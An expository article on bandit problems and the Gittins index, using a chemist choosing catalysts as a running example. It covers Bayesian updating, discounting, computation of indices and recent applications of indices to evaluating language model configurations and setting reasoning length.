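# Gittins indices and the trade-off between exploring and exploiting under discounting

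## The choice between a known option and an untried one

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs, in which an agent receives a payoff from, and learns about, only the option it chooses. Statisticians, operations researchers and computer scientists study it as the simplest setting in which an agent has to weigh immediate reward against information that could improve later choices. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. In the 1950s Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, commissioned a machine with two levers and unknown odds on each, and researchers have called the options arms ever since.

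A chemist who has to make one batch of a compound every week can choose between two catalysts. She knows from years of use that her usual catalyst turns 60% of the starting material into product. The other has never been tried on this reaction, and it will either convert the whole batch or ruin it. If a full batch counts as a payoff of 1, the usual catalyst is a known option, meaning an arm whose payoff per period is certain, at 0.6. The new catalyst is an arm with an unknown success rate, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

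Exploiting means choosing the arm with the highest expected payoff now, while exploring means choosing an arm partly to learn about it. A chemist with no idea how good the new catalyst is might expect it to work about half the time, which is less often than the usual one, so exploiting means staying with the usual one. If she does that every week, she will never find out whether the new catalyst works nine times in ten.

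Larger choices have the same structure. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* gives the examples of a researcher dividing time among favourite open problems and of someone deciding whether to browse the web, go to the library or ask a friend. It quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle, who said bandit problems involve "a conflict evident in all human action: information versus immediate payoff".

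The standard problem assumes that an arm does not change while the agent leaves it alone, and that choosing one arm has no effect on the others. If the new catalyst sits on the shelf for a year, its quality and the chemist's knowledge of it stay the same. These assumptions make an exact solution possible, though many real choices violate them.

### Learning by counting

The chemist expresses her beliefs about the new catalyst's unknown success rate, θ, as probabilities. Her probabilities before any trial are her prior, and those after she has seen some results are her posterior. For an arm that either succeeds or fails, the convenient prior is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b, and a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its mean is a/(a+b). When a = b = 1, the density is flat, so every success rate is equally likely.

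Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the probability of the observed outcome. A success has probability θ, which raises the first exponent by one, and a failure has probability 1−θ, which raises the second. The posterior is therefore another Beta distribution, with a increased by 1 after a success or b increased by 1 after a failure. Starting from the flat prior, s successes and f failures lead to Beta(1+s, 1+f), with mean (s+1)/(s+f+2). A first success raises the chemist's estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and a first failure lowers it to 1/3.

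The mean does not measure uncertainty about θ, which matters a great deal for exploring. One success and no failures give a mean of 2/3, and so do 19 successes and 9 failures, but the standard deviation of θ is about 0.24 in the first case and about 0.08 in the second. An agent that only exploits would treat these two arms as equal, but one that cares about later periods should not, because a few more trials could change its estimate of the barely tested arm and would hardly change its estimate of the other.

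A prior need not be flat. A chemist who has watched many suggested catalysts fail might start at Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.1 and has the same effect as having already seen a run of failures. One success would raise her estimate only to 0.18, and she would need thirteen successes in a row before the new catalyst looked better than the old one. Everything that follows depends on the prior, and bandit theory does not provide a way to choose a good one.

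Clinical trials are the textbook application. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, give each treatment a Beta prior and add each patient's outcome to that treatment's count of successes or failures. They describe a conflict between learning (finding out which treatment is best) and earning (treating the patients in the trial as well as possible). Learning requires giving some patients each treatment, including the worse one. They reported that, despite the close fit, nobody had yet applied the bandit model to an actual trial.

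### How much later payoffs count

How much the chemist should give up for information depends on how much she cares about later weeks. The usual measure of this is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each period of delay. A payoff of r that arrives t periods from now therefore has a present value of γ^t × r (Goel and Yan 2017, *Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*). The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of these present values.

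A known option that pays p in every period, forever, is then worth

p + γp + γ²p + … = p/(1−γ).

The multiplier 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future periods that matter to the agent. With γ = 0.9, an endless stream of equal payoffs is worth as much as ten undiscounted ones. An agent is patient if its discount factor is close to 1.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (periods) | Weight of a payoff 10 periods away | Weight of a payoff 100 periods away |
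|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The horizon indicates how quickly payoffs lose weight, but payoffs beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, a payoff 100 periods away keeps more than a third of its full weight, and the weight does not fall to 1% until about period 460. The discount factor also depends on the length of the period. A factor of 0.999 per day is equivalent to about 0.97 per thirty-day month, so factors for different period lengths can be compared only after converting them to the same period.

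An agent might discount for two reasons. It may prefer payoffs sooner, which is time preference, or it may care equally about all periods but doubt that it will be around to collect. Suppose the chemist's laboratory has a 1% chance of closing at the end of any given week, and that she gets nothing once it closes. A payoff t weeks away then reaches her with probability 0.99^t, so in expectation she faces the same problem as if she had a discount factor of 0.99 per week. The effective horizon in this case is the laboratory's average lifetime, which is 100 weeks counting the present one.

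If she has both reasons, a payoff t weeks away loses value through each of them, and the two factors multiply. With a time preference of 0.999 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period,

γ = 0.999 × 0.99 ≈ 0.989.

The agent's effective horizon is about 91 periods, compared with 1,000 on time preference alone. When both factors are close to 1, the shortfall of their product from 1 is nearly the sum of their own shortfalls (here 0.001 from time preference and 0.01 from the risk of shutdown, giving about 0.011), so the larger shortfall mostly determines the horizon. Making the agent ten times more patient, with a time preference of 0.9999, would lengthen its horizon only to 99 periods. Halving the risk of shutdown would lengthen it to about 167.

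The multiplication works only if the risk is the same in every period and does not depend on what the agent does. If the new catalyst might blow up the laboratory, the choice of arm changes the chance that the chemist can continue next week, so a single discount factor can't account for the risk.

### When a trial is worth its cost

An agent with γ = 0 gives no weight to anything after the present period. It compares 0.6 with 0.5 and uses the old catalyst every week. Such an agent can still learn by accident. If the old catalyst converted only 40% of the material, the agent would pick the new one for its higher expected payoff and would see the results. But it will never accept a lower expected payoff now in exchange for information, because information can only help later.

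For an agent with a higher γ, take the simplest plan that involves any exploring. The chemist tries the new catalyst once, stays with it forever if it works, and goes back to the old one forever if it fails. Compared with never trying it:

- The trial costs 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 in expected payoff in the first week.
- With probability 1/2 it succeeds, her estimate rises to 2/3, and she expects to gain 2/3 − 0.6 = 1/15 in every later week.
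- The later weeks together have weight γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ), so the expected gain is 1/30 × γ/(1−γ).

The gain exceeds the loss when γ/(1−γ) is greater than 3, or γ is greater than 0.75, which corresponds to an effective horizon of four weeks. If she can also return to the old catalyst after a failure in the second week, the break-even point drops to about 0.69. At the γ of 0.989 calculated above, even the simpler plan gains an expected 3.0 full batches and gives up 0.1.

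This gain comes from her freedom to keep using the new catalyst after a success and abandon it after a failure. She does not expect the trial to make the new catalyst look better, since her estimate will move to 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability and so remains 1/2 on average. If neither result could change what she did next, the trial would have no value as information, however uncertain she was.

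Patience can therefore make exploring worthwhile, but it does not always do so. Suppose the usual catalyst converts 90% of the material. One success with the new catalyst would bring its estimate to only 2/3, so she would still prefer the usual one. Eight successes in a row would bring the two level, and she would need a ninth to prefer the new catalyst on its expected payoff alone. From a flat prior, the chance of nine straight successes is one in ten. She would have to give up a good deal of product for a small chance of a small improvement, which only a much longer horizon could justify.

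Goel and Yan give a case in which both arms already have a record. Arm A stands at Beta(1, 2), with an expected payoff of 1/3. Arm B has an evenly split record so long that its success rate is almost certainly 1/2. A gambler with γ = 0 plays B, while one whose discount factor falls short of 1 by only 10^−40 starts with A. A much lower discount factor is enough to justify starting with A, as shown by a gambler who plays A, switches to B at the first failure, and stays with A permanently after two successes. The first play has an expected payoff 1/6 lower than B's. The second has the same expected payoff as B, because one success has already raised A's mean to 1/2. Two successes in a row have a probability of 1/6 and raise the mean to 3/5, which is 1/10 higher than B's in every later period. This plan has a higher expected discounted payoff than always playing B once γ exceeds about 0.92, an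 effective horizon of about twelve periods.

### From Thompson to Gittins

Calculations like these are easy for one untried arm and a simple plan. Statisticians took about forty years to work out how to find the best possible plan for several uncertain arms.

William R. Thompson, who worked in the pathology department at Yale, published the first paper on the problem, *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another* (1933). He traced his interest to "problems of research planning" and defended using scanty data to guide decisions that have to be made before more can be collected. He proposed giving each treatment to a share of patients equal to the probability that it is the better one. If that probability is P for one treatment and Q = 1 − P for the other, the chance of giving a patient the worse treatment is 2PQ, or 18% when P = 0.9. Always choosing the treatment that is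 probably better would reduce this to 10%, so Thompson's rule accepts some extra risk for the present patient to keep testing the other treatment.

*On the Theory of Apportionment* (Thompson, 1935) describes a folded cardboard box used to choose between two treatments. It held two kinds of ball bearings, one dulled with copper sulphate, and each treatment had one more ball in the box than it had had trials. Thompson shook the box, let the balls line up at random, and read off the next treatment from the order in which the two kinds appeared. For example, after one success for one treatment and no trials of the other, the untried treatment had a one in three chance of going next, which is exactly the probability, under flat priors, that it was the better one. Thompson then simulated trials with the box. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, the worse treatment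 received 5, 9, 7 and 5 of the 40 patients in four runs, compared with 20 under an even split. With failure rates of 3/4 and 1/2, which are harder to tell apart, the worse treatment received 23 of 100 patients in one run and 14 in another.

Most later work took up the version of the problem that Herbert Robbins posed in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined a player with two coins of unknown bias, a fixed number of tosses and a dollar for every head, and asked how the player should choose a coin for each toss to win the most. He saw this as a simplified form of the question "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". He first considered a rule that stays with a coin after heads and switches after tails. In the long run, this rule loses at most about 17 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while picking a coin at random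 and sticking to it can lose an average of 50 cents per toss.

He also gave a rule whose average loss approaches zero whatever the two coins are like. Under this rule, a player tosses each coin at fixed times that become rarer and rarer, and otherwise tosses the coin with the better average so far. Later writers call the total of such losses regret. Robbins did not claim that his rule was the best possible, and he wrote that optimum solutions were not known. The National Academy of Sciences memoir of Robbins (2024) credits him with creating the research area in these years, though Thompson had worked on a closely related problem two decades earlier.

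The obstacle was the size of the calculation. The mathematician Richard Bellman's method, dynamic programming, finds the best plan by working backwards from a distant final period, and it needs a value for every possible combination of the arms' records. By Villar and colleagues' formula, three treatments with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cut-off at 100 periods require about 1.1 billion calculations. Every further treatment multiplies the number. The problem gained a reputation for being hopeless. Whittle told of an eminent colleague who, when asked how he would respond to news of a solution, replied that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

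John Gittins came to the problem from industrial research. His 1968 doctoral thesis dealt with the optimal allocation of resources in chemical research, and he went on to build models for planning pharmaceutical research. He and D. M. Jones presented their solution at the European Meeting of Statisticians in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Thompson and Robbins had counted every trial equally. Gittins and Jones discounted later rewards, which allowed them to give each arm a number that depends only on that arm's own record and the discount factor γ. An agent that always chooses the arm with the highest number, now called the Gittins index, does as well as any plan can.

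## What an untried option is worth: the Gittins index

The Gittins index of an untried arm is the reward a known option must give for an agent to have no reason to prefer either one. The agent should try the arm if the known option gives almost nothing, but not if it gives more than the arm ever could, so the index lies somewhere in between.

The index puts uncertain arms on the same scale as certain ones. At γ = 0.9, the chemist's new catalyst, with a flat prior, has an expected payoff of 0.5 and an index of 0.70. She should try it if her usual catalyst converts less than 70% of the material, but not if it converts more. The difference of 0.20 is the arm's exploration premium, the value added by the chance to learn about the arm and act on what she learns.

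### Three definitions of the same number

Suppose the known option pays λ in every period. An agent that starts with the arm can switch later to the known option. It will then never have a reason to come back, because the arm does not change while the agent is away and the agent learns nothing new about it. So the agent only has to decide when to quit. A plan for quitting is a stopping rule, which can use everything the agent has seen so far but not the future. Weber illustrates this restriction with a joke recipe for toast by the statistician David Kendall, which is to wait until the toast starts to smoke and then take seven seconds less. The recipe is impossible to follow because the cook learns the right moment only after it has passed.

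Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the payoffs from successive plays of the arm, and τ for the number of plays before the agent quits, which must be at least one. The index is the λ that satisfies

λ/(1−γ) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1) + γ^τ × λ/(1−γ)].

The left side is the value of taking the known option forever, and the right side is the value of starting with the arm and quitting at the best time.

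The same number is also a fair price. Imagine a casino that charges a gambler λ for each play, makes him play at least once and then lets him leave whenever he likes. Weber defines the fair charge as the most the gambler would be willing to pay per play on these terms. An agent that gives up λ from a known option in order to play the arm is in the same position as a gambler who pays λ, so the fair charge equals the index. At that charge the best stopping rule breaks even, and every other rule loses money or at most breaks even too:

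max over τ of E[(r₀−λ) + γ(r₁−λ) + … + γ^(τ−1)(r_(τ−1)−λ)] = 0.

Moving λ to the other side of this equation gives a third definition, which is the one most textbooks print. For any stopping rule, divide the expected discounted payoff by the expected discounted time that the agent spends on the arm:

index = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

The index is the highest payoff per unit of discounted time that any stopping rule can achieve. Playing once and quitting achieves the arm's expected payoff, so the index can't be lower than that and the exploration premium can't be negative. The index also can't exceed the arm's highest possible payoff. The best rule is to quit as soon as the arm's current index drops below its starting index.

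The ratio is easy to calculate for an arm with a few possible states. *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2014) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.75 and an arm whose four states have rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4. From the state with a reward of 16, the arm moves to the state with a reward of 30 with probability 0.8. The best rule is to play once and continue only if the arm reaches that state. The expected discounted reward is 16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30 = 34, the expected discounted time is 1 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the index is 34/1.6 = 21.25. The state with a reward of 19 leads to the state with a reward of 30 with a probability of only 0.1, and its index is 20.37. An agent with one arm in each of these two states should play the one with the lower immediate reward. The agent knows all the probabilities, so it isn't learning about an unknown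 quality here. The index measures the value of any arm whose prospects change only when the agent plays it, and learning is one way for prospects to change.

### An arm that one trial settles

The simplest uncertain arm either pays H in every period forever, with probability p, or pays nothing, and a single trial reveals which. An agent compares it with a known option that pays λ. If the trial succeeds, the agent stays and collects H/(1−γ) in total. If it fails, the agent gets nothing this period and takes the known option from the next one, which is worth γλ/(1−γ). The agent is indifferent when

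λ/(1−γ) = p × H/(1−γ) + (1−p) × γλ/(1−γ).

Multiplying by 1−γ and collecting the terms in λ gives λ × (1 − γ(1−p)) = pH, so that

index = pH / (1 − γ(1−p)).

The ratio definition gives the same formula. It divides the expected discounted payoff, pH/(1−γ), by the expected discounted time, p/(1−γ) + (1−p). The time has this form because the agent stays forever after a success and for one period after a failure.

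With H = 1, the index depends on p and γ as follows.

| Chance of success p | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

An agent with γ = 0.99 should be almost indifferent between a certain payoff of 0.5 per period and a single try at an option that has a 1% chance of paying 1 every period and otherwise pays nothing. The trial lowers its expected payoff now by 0.49. With probability 0.01 it gains 0.5 in every later period, and those periods have a total discounted weight of 99, so the expected gain is 0.495.

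If N is the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the formula becomes H × pN/(pN + 1 − p), which reaches half of H when N equals the odds against success. An option with a one-in-ten chance of success therefore needs an effective horizon of 9 periods to be worth half its prize, and one with a one-in-a-hundred chance needs 99. The exploration premium is zero when p is 0 or 1, because there is nothing to find out, and it is largest at p = 1/(1+√N). For γ = 0.99, that is a chance of one in eleven, where the index is 0.91 of the prize and the premium is 0.82 of it.

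These values are high for long shots, and they depend on the assumption that one trial shows for certain whether an arm is good. A failed trial then uses up only one period, while a success gives a reward in every period from then on. If it took ten failures to recognise a worthless arm, exploring it would use up far more periods and the index would be lower.

### An arm that sometimes succeeds

The new catalyst is a harder case because its success rate could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each trial gives only partial evidence about it. The table, from Weber's slides, shows the index at γ = 0.9 for an arm whose success rate currently has a Beta(a, b) distribution. The top left entry is for a flat prior. Each success moves the agent one column to the right, and each failure moves it one row down.

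| | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 | a = 5 | a = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 0.7029 | 0.8001 | 0.8452 | 0.8723 | 0.8905 | 0.9039 |
| b = 2 | 0.5001 | 0.6346 | 0.7072 | 0.7539 | 0.7869 | 0.8115 |
| b = 3 | 0.3796 | 0.5163 | 0.6010 | 0.6579 | 0.6996 | 0.7318 |
| b = 4 | 0.3021 | 0.4342 | 0.5184 | 0.5809 | 0.6276 | 0.6642 |
| b = 5 | 0.2488 | 0.3720 | 0.4561 | 0.5179 | 0.5676 | 0.6071 |
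| b = 6 | 0.2103 | 0.3245 | 0.4058 | 0.4677 | 0.5168 | 0.5581 |
| b = 7 | 0.1815 | 0.2871 | 0.3647 | 0.4257 | 0.4748 | 0.5156 |

The chemist's usual catalyst is worth 0.6 per use, so she should use the new one as long as its entry in the table is above 0.6. The entry starts at 0.7029, and she tries it. If it fails, the entry drops to 0.5001 and she returns to the usual catalyst for good. If it succeeds and then fails, the entry is 0.6346 and she carries on, although she expects it to work only half the time. A second failure at that point lowers the entry to 0.5163 and ends the experiment. After two successes and two failures, the entry is 0.6010, just high enough that she should try once more.

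The entry for Beta(1, 2) also lowers the threshold for Goel and Yan's gambler. Under the simple plan, such an arm was worth trying against a near-certain 0.5 once γ exceeded about 0.92. Its index of 0.5001 means that, under the best plan, it is worth trying from just below γ = 0.9.

According to Chakravorty and Mahajan, Bellman proved that a success always raises the index of such an arm and a failure always lowers it. An agent using the index therefore never leaves an arm right after a success. Robbins's first rule correctly stays after a success, but it should not switch after every failure.

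Down the diagonal of the table, the expected payoff is always 0.5, but the index falls from 0.7029 at Beta(1, 1) to 0.5581 at Beta(6, 6). The exploration premium shrinks from 0.203 to 0.058, while the standard deviation of the success rate only halves, from 0.29 to 0.14. The premium shrinks faster because, as evidence accumulates, there is less left to discover and each new trial also changes the estimate by less.

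Weber uses the table to compare two drugs. From flat priors, the first has had one success and two failures and stands at Beta(2, 3), and the second has had five successes and six failures and stands at Beta(6, 7). The next patient has a 40% chance of recovering on the first drug and a 46% chance on the second. The indices are 0.5163 and 0.5156, so a doctor who discounts at 0.9 per patient should give the first drug, which looks worse. (The slides state the two chances as 3/7 and 7/15, which are one success and one failure too far along. Under that reading the entry of 0.7029 would belong to Beta(2, 2), and even an agent who could learn the exact success rate of such an arm from a single trial would value it at only 0.7022.)

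The doctor in this example gives up six percentage points of expected payoff for one patient in exchange for information. The arm with the lower expected payoff can therefore be the right choice, but here the two indices differ by less than 0.001, so choosing the second drug would lose her almost nothing in the long run. An impatient doctor would choose the second drug.

### How to compute an index

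For decades many statisticians considered the index too difficult to compute for everyday use. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, argued that this reputation was out of date and published software along with the method. His calculation follows the first definition directly:

1. Guess a payoff λ for the known option.
2. Choose a cut-off of N trials and assume that the agent learns nothing after it. At the cut-off, an arm with posterior mean m is worth (m−λ)/(1−γ) more than the known option if m is above λ. Otherwise the agent leaves, and the extra value is 0.
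3. Work backwards one trial at a time. Before each trial the extra value of the arm is m − λ + γ × [m × (value after a success) + (1−m) × (value after a failure)], or 0 if that is negative.
4. If the extra value at the start is positive, the guess was too low. If it is 0, the guess was too high. Take the midpoint of the remaining interval and repeat.

A cut-off of two trials is short enough to work through by hand. This example uses γ = 0.9, a flat prior and a first guess of λ = 0.7. After two successes the mean is 3/4, and staying is worth 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 more than leaving. After any other pair of results the mean is at most 1/2, and the agent leaves. After one success the mean is 2/3, and one more trial is worth 0.667 − 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.667 × 0.5 = 0.267. After one failure the agent leaves. At the start, the first trial is worth 0.5 − 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.267 = −0.08, so 0.7 is too high. A guess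 of 0.65 gives +0.13, so it is too low. Repeatedly halving the interval between the two guesses leads to 0.681, compared with the exact index of 0.703. The estimate is too low because the short cut-off ignores what the agent could learn from the third trial onwards.

Each round halves the interval, so 14 rounds narrow an interval of width 1 to less than 0.0001. The cut-off affects accuracy more. Edwards measured the error for a flat prior by comparing the result at each cut-off with a calculation that extended 2,000 trials ahead.

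| Cut-off (trials) | Error at γ = 0.9 | Error at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0083 | 0.0374 |
| 60 | 0.0001 | 0.0283 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.0176 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.0056 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0007 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.00001 |

The errors are much smaller than the reward available beyond the cut-off. At γ = 0.99 and 200 trials, the later periods could yield up to 13.4 in total, yet the index is off by only 0.0056. An agent who is still playing the arm after 200 trials knows its quality well, so assuming that the agent learns nothing more changes the index little. Edwards computed the indices of 5,151 records, with a cut-off of 200 and an accuracy of 0.0001, in just over four minutes on one processor. Discount factors very close to 1 are harder because they need long cut-offs and indices for many more records.

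Small errors in an index do little harm, because an approximate index changes the agent's choice only when two arms are nearly tied, and then the wrong arm is almost as good as the right one. Chakravorty and Mahajan cite a theorem of Katehakis and Veinott that an agent using indices within ε of the true ones performs within ε of the best possible.

An arm's index does not depend on the other arms, so ten arms with 100 states each can be handled by solving ten separate 100-state problems instead of one problem with 100^10 states. Chakravorty and Mahajan describe several exact algorithms for arms with a finite number of states. The algorithms start with the state that has the highest immediate payoff, whose index equals that payoff, and then find the remaining indices in descending order.

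### Payoffs on a continuous scale

Many payoffs are amounts, such as the yield of a batch in grams, rather than successes or failures. The standard model for such payoffs assumes that an arm's payoffs are normally distributed around an unknown mean, with a known standard deviation s, and that the agent's prior for that mean is also normal. This prior carries as much information as k observations, where k need not be a whole number. A vague prior has a small k, and each observation adds 1 to k.

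For such an arm the index has a convenient form:

index = expected payoff + s × g(k, γ).

The function g is the exploration premium of a normal arm with a standard deviation of 1. The premium does not depend on the expected payoff, so one list of values of g for each discount factor covers all normal arms. For the success-or-failure arms above, the premium does depend on the expected payoff, so an arm at Beta(1, 1) and a much worse arm that is equally well tested have different premiums. The premium falls as k grows.

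Computing g takes more work, because the posterior mean can take any value. Edwards replaced the continuous range with a grid that extended only three standard deviations above the starting mean, and he had the agent quit whenever the posterior mean fell below its starting value. The second shortcut introduces no error, because an agent with a lower estimate and less uncertainty than at the start has a lower index, so quitting is optimal. With a cut-off of 140 trials and a grid spacing of 0.01, the results were accurate to better than three decimal places for discount factors up to 0.99, and each value of k took 12 seconds to compute.

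### Ceilings and floors

An agent that does not need the exact index can trap it between a ceiling and a floor. A way to get the ceiling comes from Gutin and Farias, in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, presented at a conference in 2016. They assume that, after K trials, somebody tells the agent the arm's true quality. The agent then decides with full knowledge whether to stay. An agent with this extra help can't do worse than one without it, so the resulting "optimistic" index is at least as high as the true one. For K = 1 it is the solution of a single equation,

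λ = μ + γ × E[max(λ − R, 0)],

where R is the arm's unknown average payoff and μ is its expected value. If R is either H or 0, this gives the one-trial formula again. For a flat prior on a success rate, it gives λ = (1 − √(1−γ))/γ, or 0.760 at γ = 0.9. Looking two trials ahead lowers the ceiling to 0.733 and three trials ahead to 0.720, compared with the true index of 0.703. In the journal version of the paper, Farias and Gutin (2022), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, proved that the ceiling never rises as K grows and that it converges to the exact index.

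The ceiling also helps separate the sources of an exploration premium. The following arms all have an expected payoff of 0.5, and their indices are calculated at γ = 0.9. An arm that certainly pays 0.5 has an index of 0.5. The flat-prior arm, whose success rate the agent must learn from successes and failures, has an index of 0.703. If a single trial revealed that success rate exactly, the index would be 0.760. An arm that pays either 1 or 0 forever, and reveals which in one trial, has an index of 0.909. Most of the last arm's advantage over the flat-prior arm comes from its wider range of possible qualities, and the rest comes from faster learning.

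Any stopping rule gives a lower bound on the index, because its ratio of payoff to time is at most the index. One crude rule is to quit at the first failure if it comes within the first n trials, and otherwise to stay forever. For a flat prior at γ = 0.99, the best n is 12, which gives a ratio of just under 0.858. The table combines lower bounds like this one with upper bounds from three trials of look-ahead.

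| Arm | Expected payoff | Index at γ = 0.9 | Index at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.7029 | between 0.857 and 0.890 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.667 | 0.8001 | between 0.903 and 0.930 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.333 | 0.5001 | between 0.663 and 0.731 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.500 | 0.6346 | between 0.760 and 0.815 |

Chakravorty and Mahajan note that the standard book by Gittins, Glazebrook and Weber gives values to four decimal places for discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99. The ranges above show that lengthening the effective horizon from 10 periods to 100 raises the exploration premium of the flat-prior arm from 0.20 to at least 0.35. The index never falls as γ rises, a result that Chakravorty and Mahajan attribute to Frank Kelly.

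If the usual catalyst has a reward of 0.6, a chemist with γ = 0.99 would keep testing the new one after a first failure, because its index would still be at least 0.663, but the chemist with γ = 0.9 would drop it. If the usual catalyst's reward were 0.9, even the chemist with γ = 0.99 would not try the new one, because its index before any test is below 0.89.

For arms with more evidence behind them, simple formulas are available. One by Whittle adds to the mean μ of a Beta(a, b) arm a premium of

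μ(1−μ) / [n√((2c + 1/n)μ(1−μ)) + μ − 1/2],

where n = a + b and c = ln(1/γ). For Beta(8, 8) at γ = 0.9 this gives 0.560, and the exact index is 0.545. Another family of approximations, which suits very patient agents, reads the index off as a quantile of the posterior, and it belongs to the theory of regret.

Gutin and Farias tested how well an agent does with approximate indices. They simulated 1,000 problems, each with ten success-or-failure arms whose success rates they drew from a flat prior, and let each method choose arms for 1,000 periods. They scored the methods by regret, which counts every period equally, so they increased γ as the experiment went on.

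| Method | Average regret | Computing time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gittins index | 17.5 | hours |
| Optimistic index, three trials ahead | 18.0 | 0.89 seconds |
| Optimistic index, one trial ahead | 18.1 | 0.19 seconds |
| Information-directed sampling | 19.0 | 8.11 seconds |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.7 | 0.05 seconds |
| Thompson's rule | 27.4 | 0.01 seconds |

Information-directed sampling weighs expected losses against the information a choice brings, and Bayes-UCB ranks arms by a high quantile of their posterior. The optimistic index was about 15% away from the exact index with one trial of look-ahead and about 4% away with three, but the average regret hardly changed. Regret varied widely between runs. For the one-trial version, the middle half of the runs had regret between about 6 and 28, so the differences among the top three rows are too small to mean much, while the gap to Thompson's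 rule is large. In a similar test with normal payoffs, the one-trial index had an average regret of 49.2, compared with 55.8 for information-directed sampling and 67.4 for Thompson's rule.

### Computed indices in the running of AI models

Two papers from 2026 use indices to decide how to allocate computing power to language models. Neither problem involves discounting. The agent loses some reward with each step of exploration and at the end collects only the best thing it has found, so the index has to weigh the chance of improvement against that loss.

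*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025), a tutorial on such extensions, explains this version with closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a reward v, and the agent may stop at any time and keep one reward it has seen. The index G of a closed box is the certain reward that would make the agent indifferent to opening it, so E[max(v − G, 0)] = c. Suppose the agent already has 10 in hand and can open two boxes at a cost of 1 each. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, box B contains 18 with probability 1/5, and both are otherwise empty. The index of A is 12, because (14 − 12)/2 = 1, and the index of B is 13, because (18 − 13)/5 = 1. If the agent could open only one box, A would be better, with an expected gain of 1.0 compared with 0.6 for B. But the agent can open the other box if the first is empty, so starting with B gives 11.4 on average and starting with A gives 11.3. The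 box with the higher index is therefore the better one to open first, even though looking only one step ahead favors A.

Xie, He and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*, apply this to choosing a language model. A company may have a benchmark of a thousand questions and a hundred candidate configurations, each a combination of model, prompt and settings. Running every configuration on every question is expensive and mostly wasteful, because a few dozen questions are enough to rule out the worst configurations. Their method, GittinsEval, treats each configuration as an arm and a small batch of questions as one play. It keeps a normal posterior for each configuration's score. The index is the posterior mean plus an adjustment that depends on the configuration's price, the remaining uncertainty and the number of questions left. The adjustments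 do not depend on the scores, so the program computes them in advance and looks them up during the evaluation. At each step it runs the unfinished configuration with the highest index, and it stops when a fully tested configuration has the highest index.

GittinsEval uses a separate rule to recommend a configuration before testing ends, choosing the one with the highest posterior mean minus one standard deviation. Greater uncertainty therefore makes a configuration more likely to be tested next but less likely to be recommended.

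Xie and colleagues tested the method on recorded answers from existing benchmarks, including 122 configurations on 1,000 mathematics questions and 1,500 configurations on each of 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The recommended configuration was often almost as good as the best one after 1% to 2% of the cost of a full evaluation. If every answer costs the same, that is 1,220 to 2,440 of the 122,000 mathematics answers, or 10 to 20 per configuration on average. The stopping rule usually ended the evaluation at 1% to 10% of the full cost.

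These savings are large, but some of the advantage over other methods depends on the set-up. The researchers chose the prior for the stronger of the two variants using average scores from the same benchmarks, which they also used to set the batch sizes and the weight on cost. A form of Thompson's rule did about as well on two benchmarks when all configurations cost the same, and two Bayesian optimisation methods sometimes did better on MMLU subjects with few questions. The proof that the index is optimal covers only the case where the chosen configuration must complete the whole benchmark, and it treats the configurations as unrelated, although many were the same model with a different prompt.

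Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, use an index to decide how long a model should reason about a question. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, measured in tokens (fragments of words), before it answers. More tokens often improve the answer, but they cost time and money. The researchers trained a small add-on to forecast p, the probability that the model will answer correctly if it continues for t more tokens. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each token costs λ, the index of continuing is the G for which p × (1 − G) = λt, so

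G = 1 − λt/p.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and 1,000 tokens cost 0.02. If 5,000 more tokens would give a 50% chance of a correct answer, the index is 1 − 0.10/0.5 = 0.80. If 2,000 more would give a 30% chance, it is 1 − 0.04/0.3 = 0.87. The method picks the length with the highest index and stops when the index falls below the value of the best answer so far. The user can change the token price λ without retraining the model.

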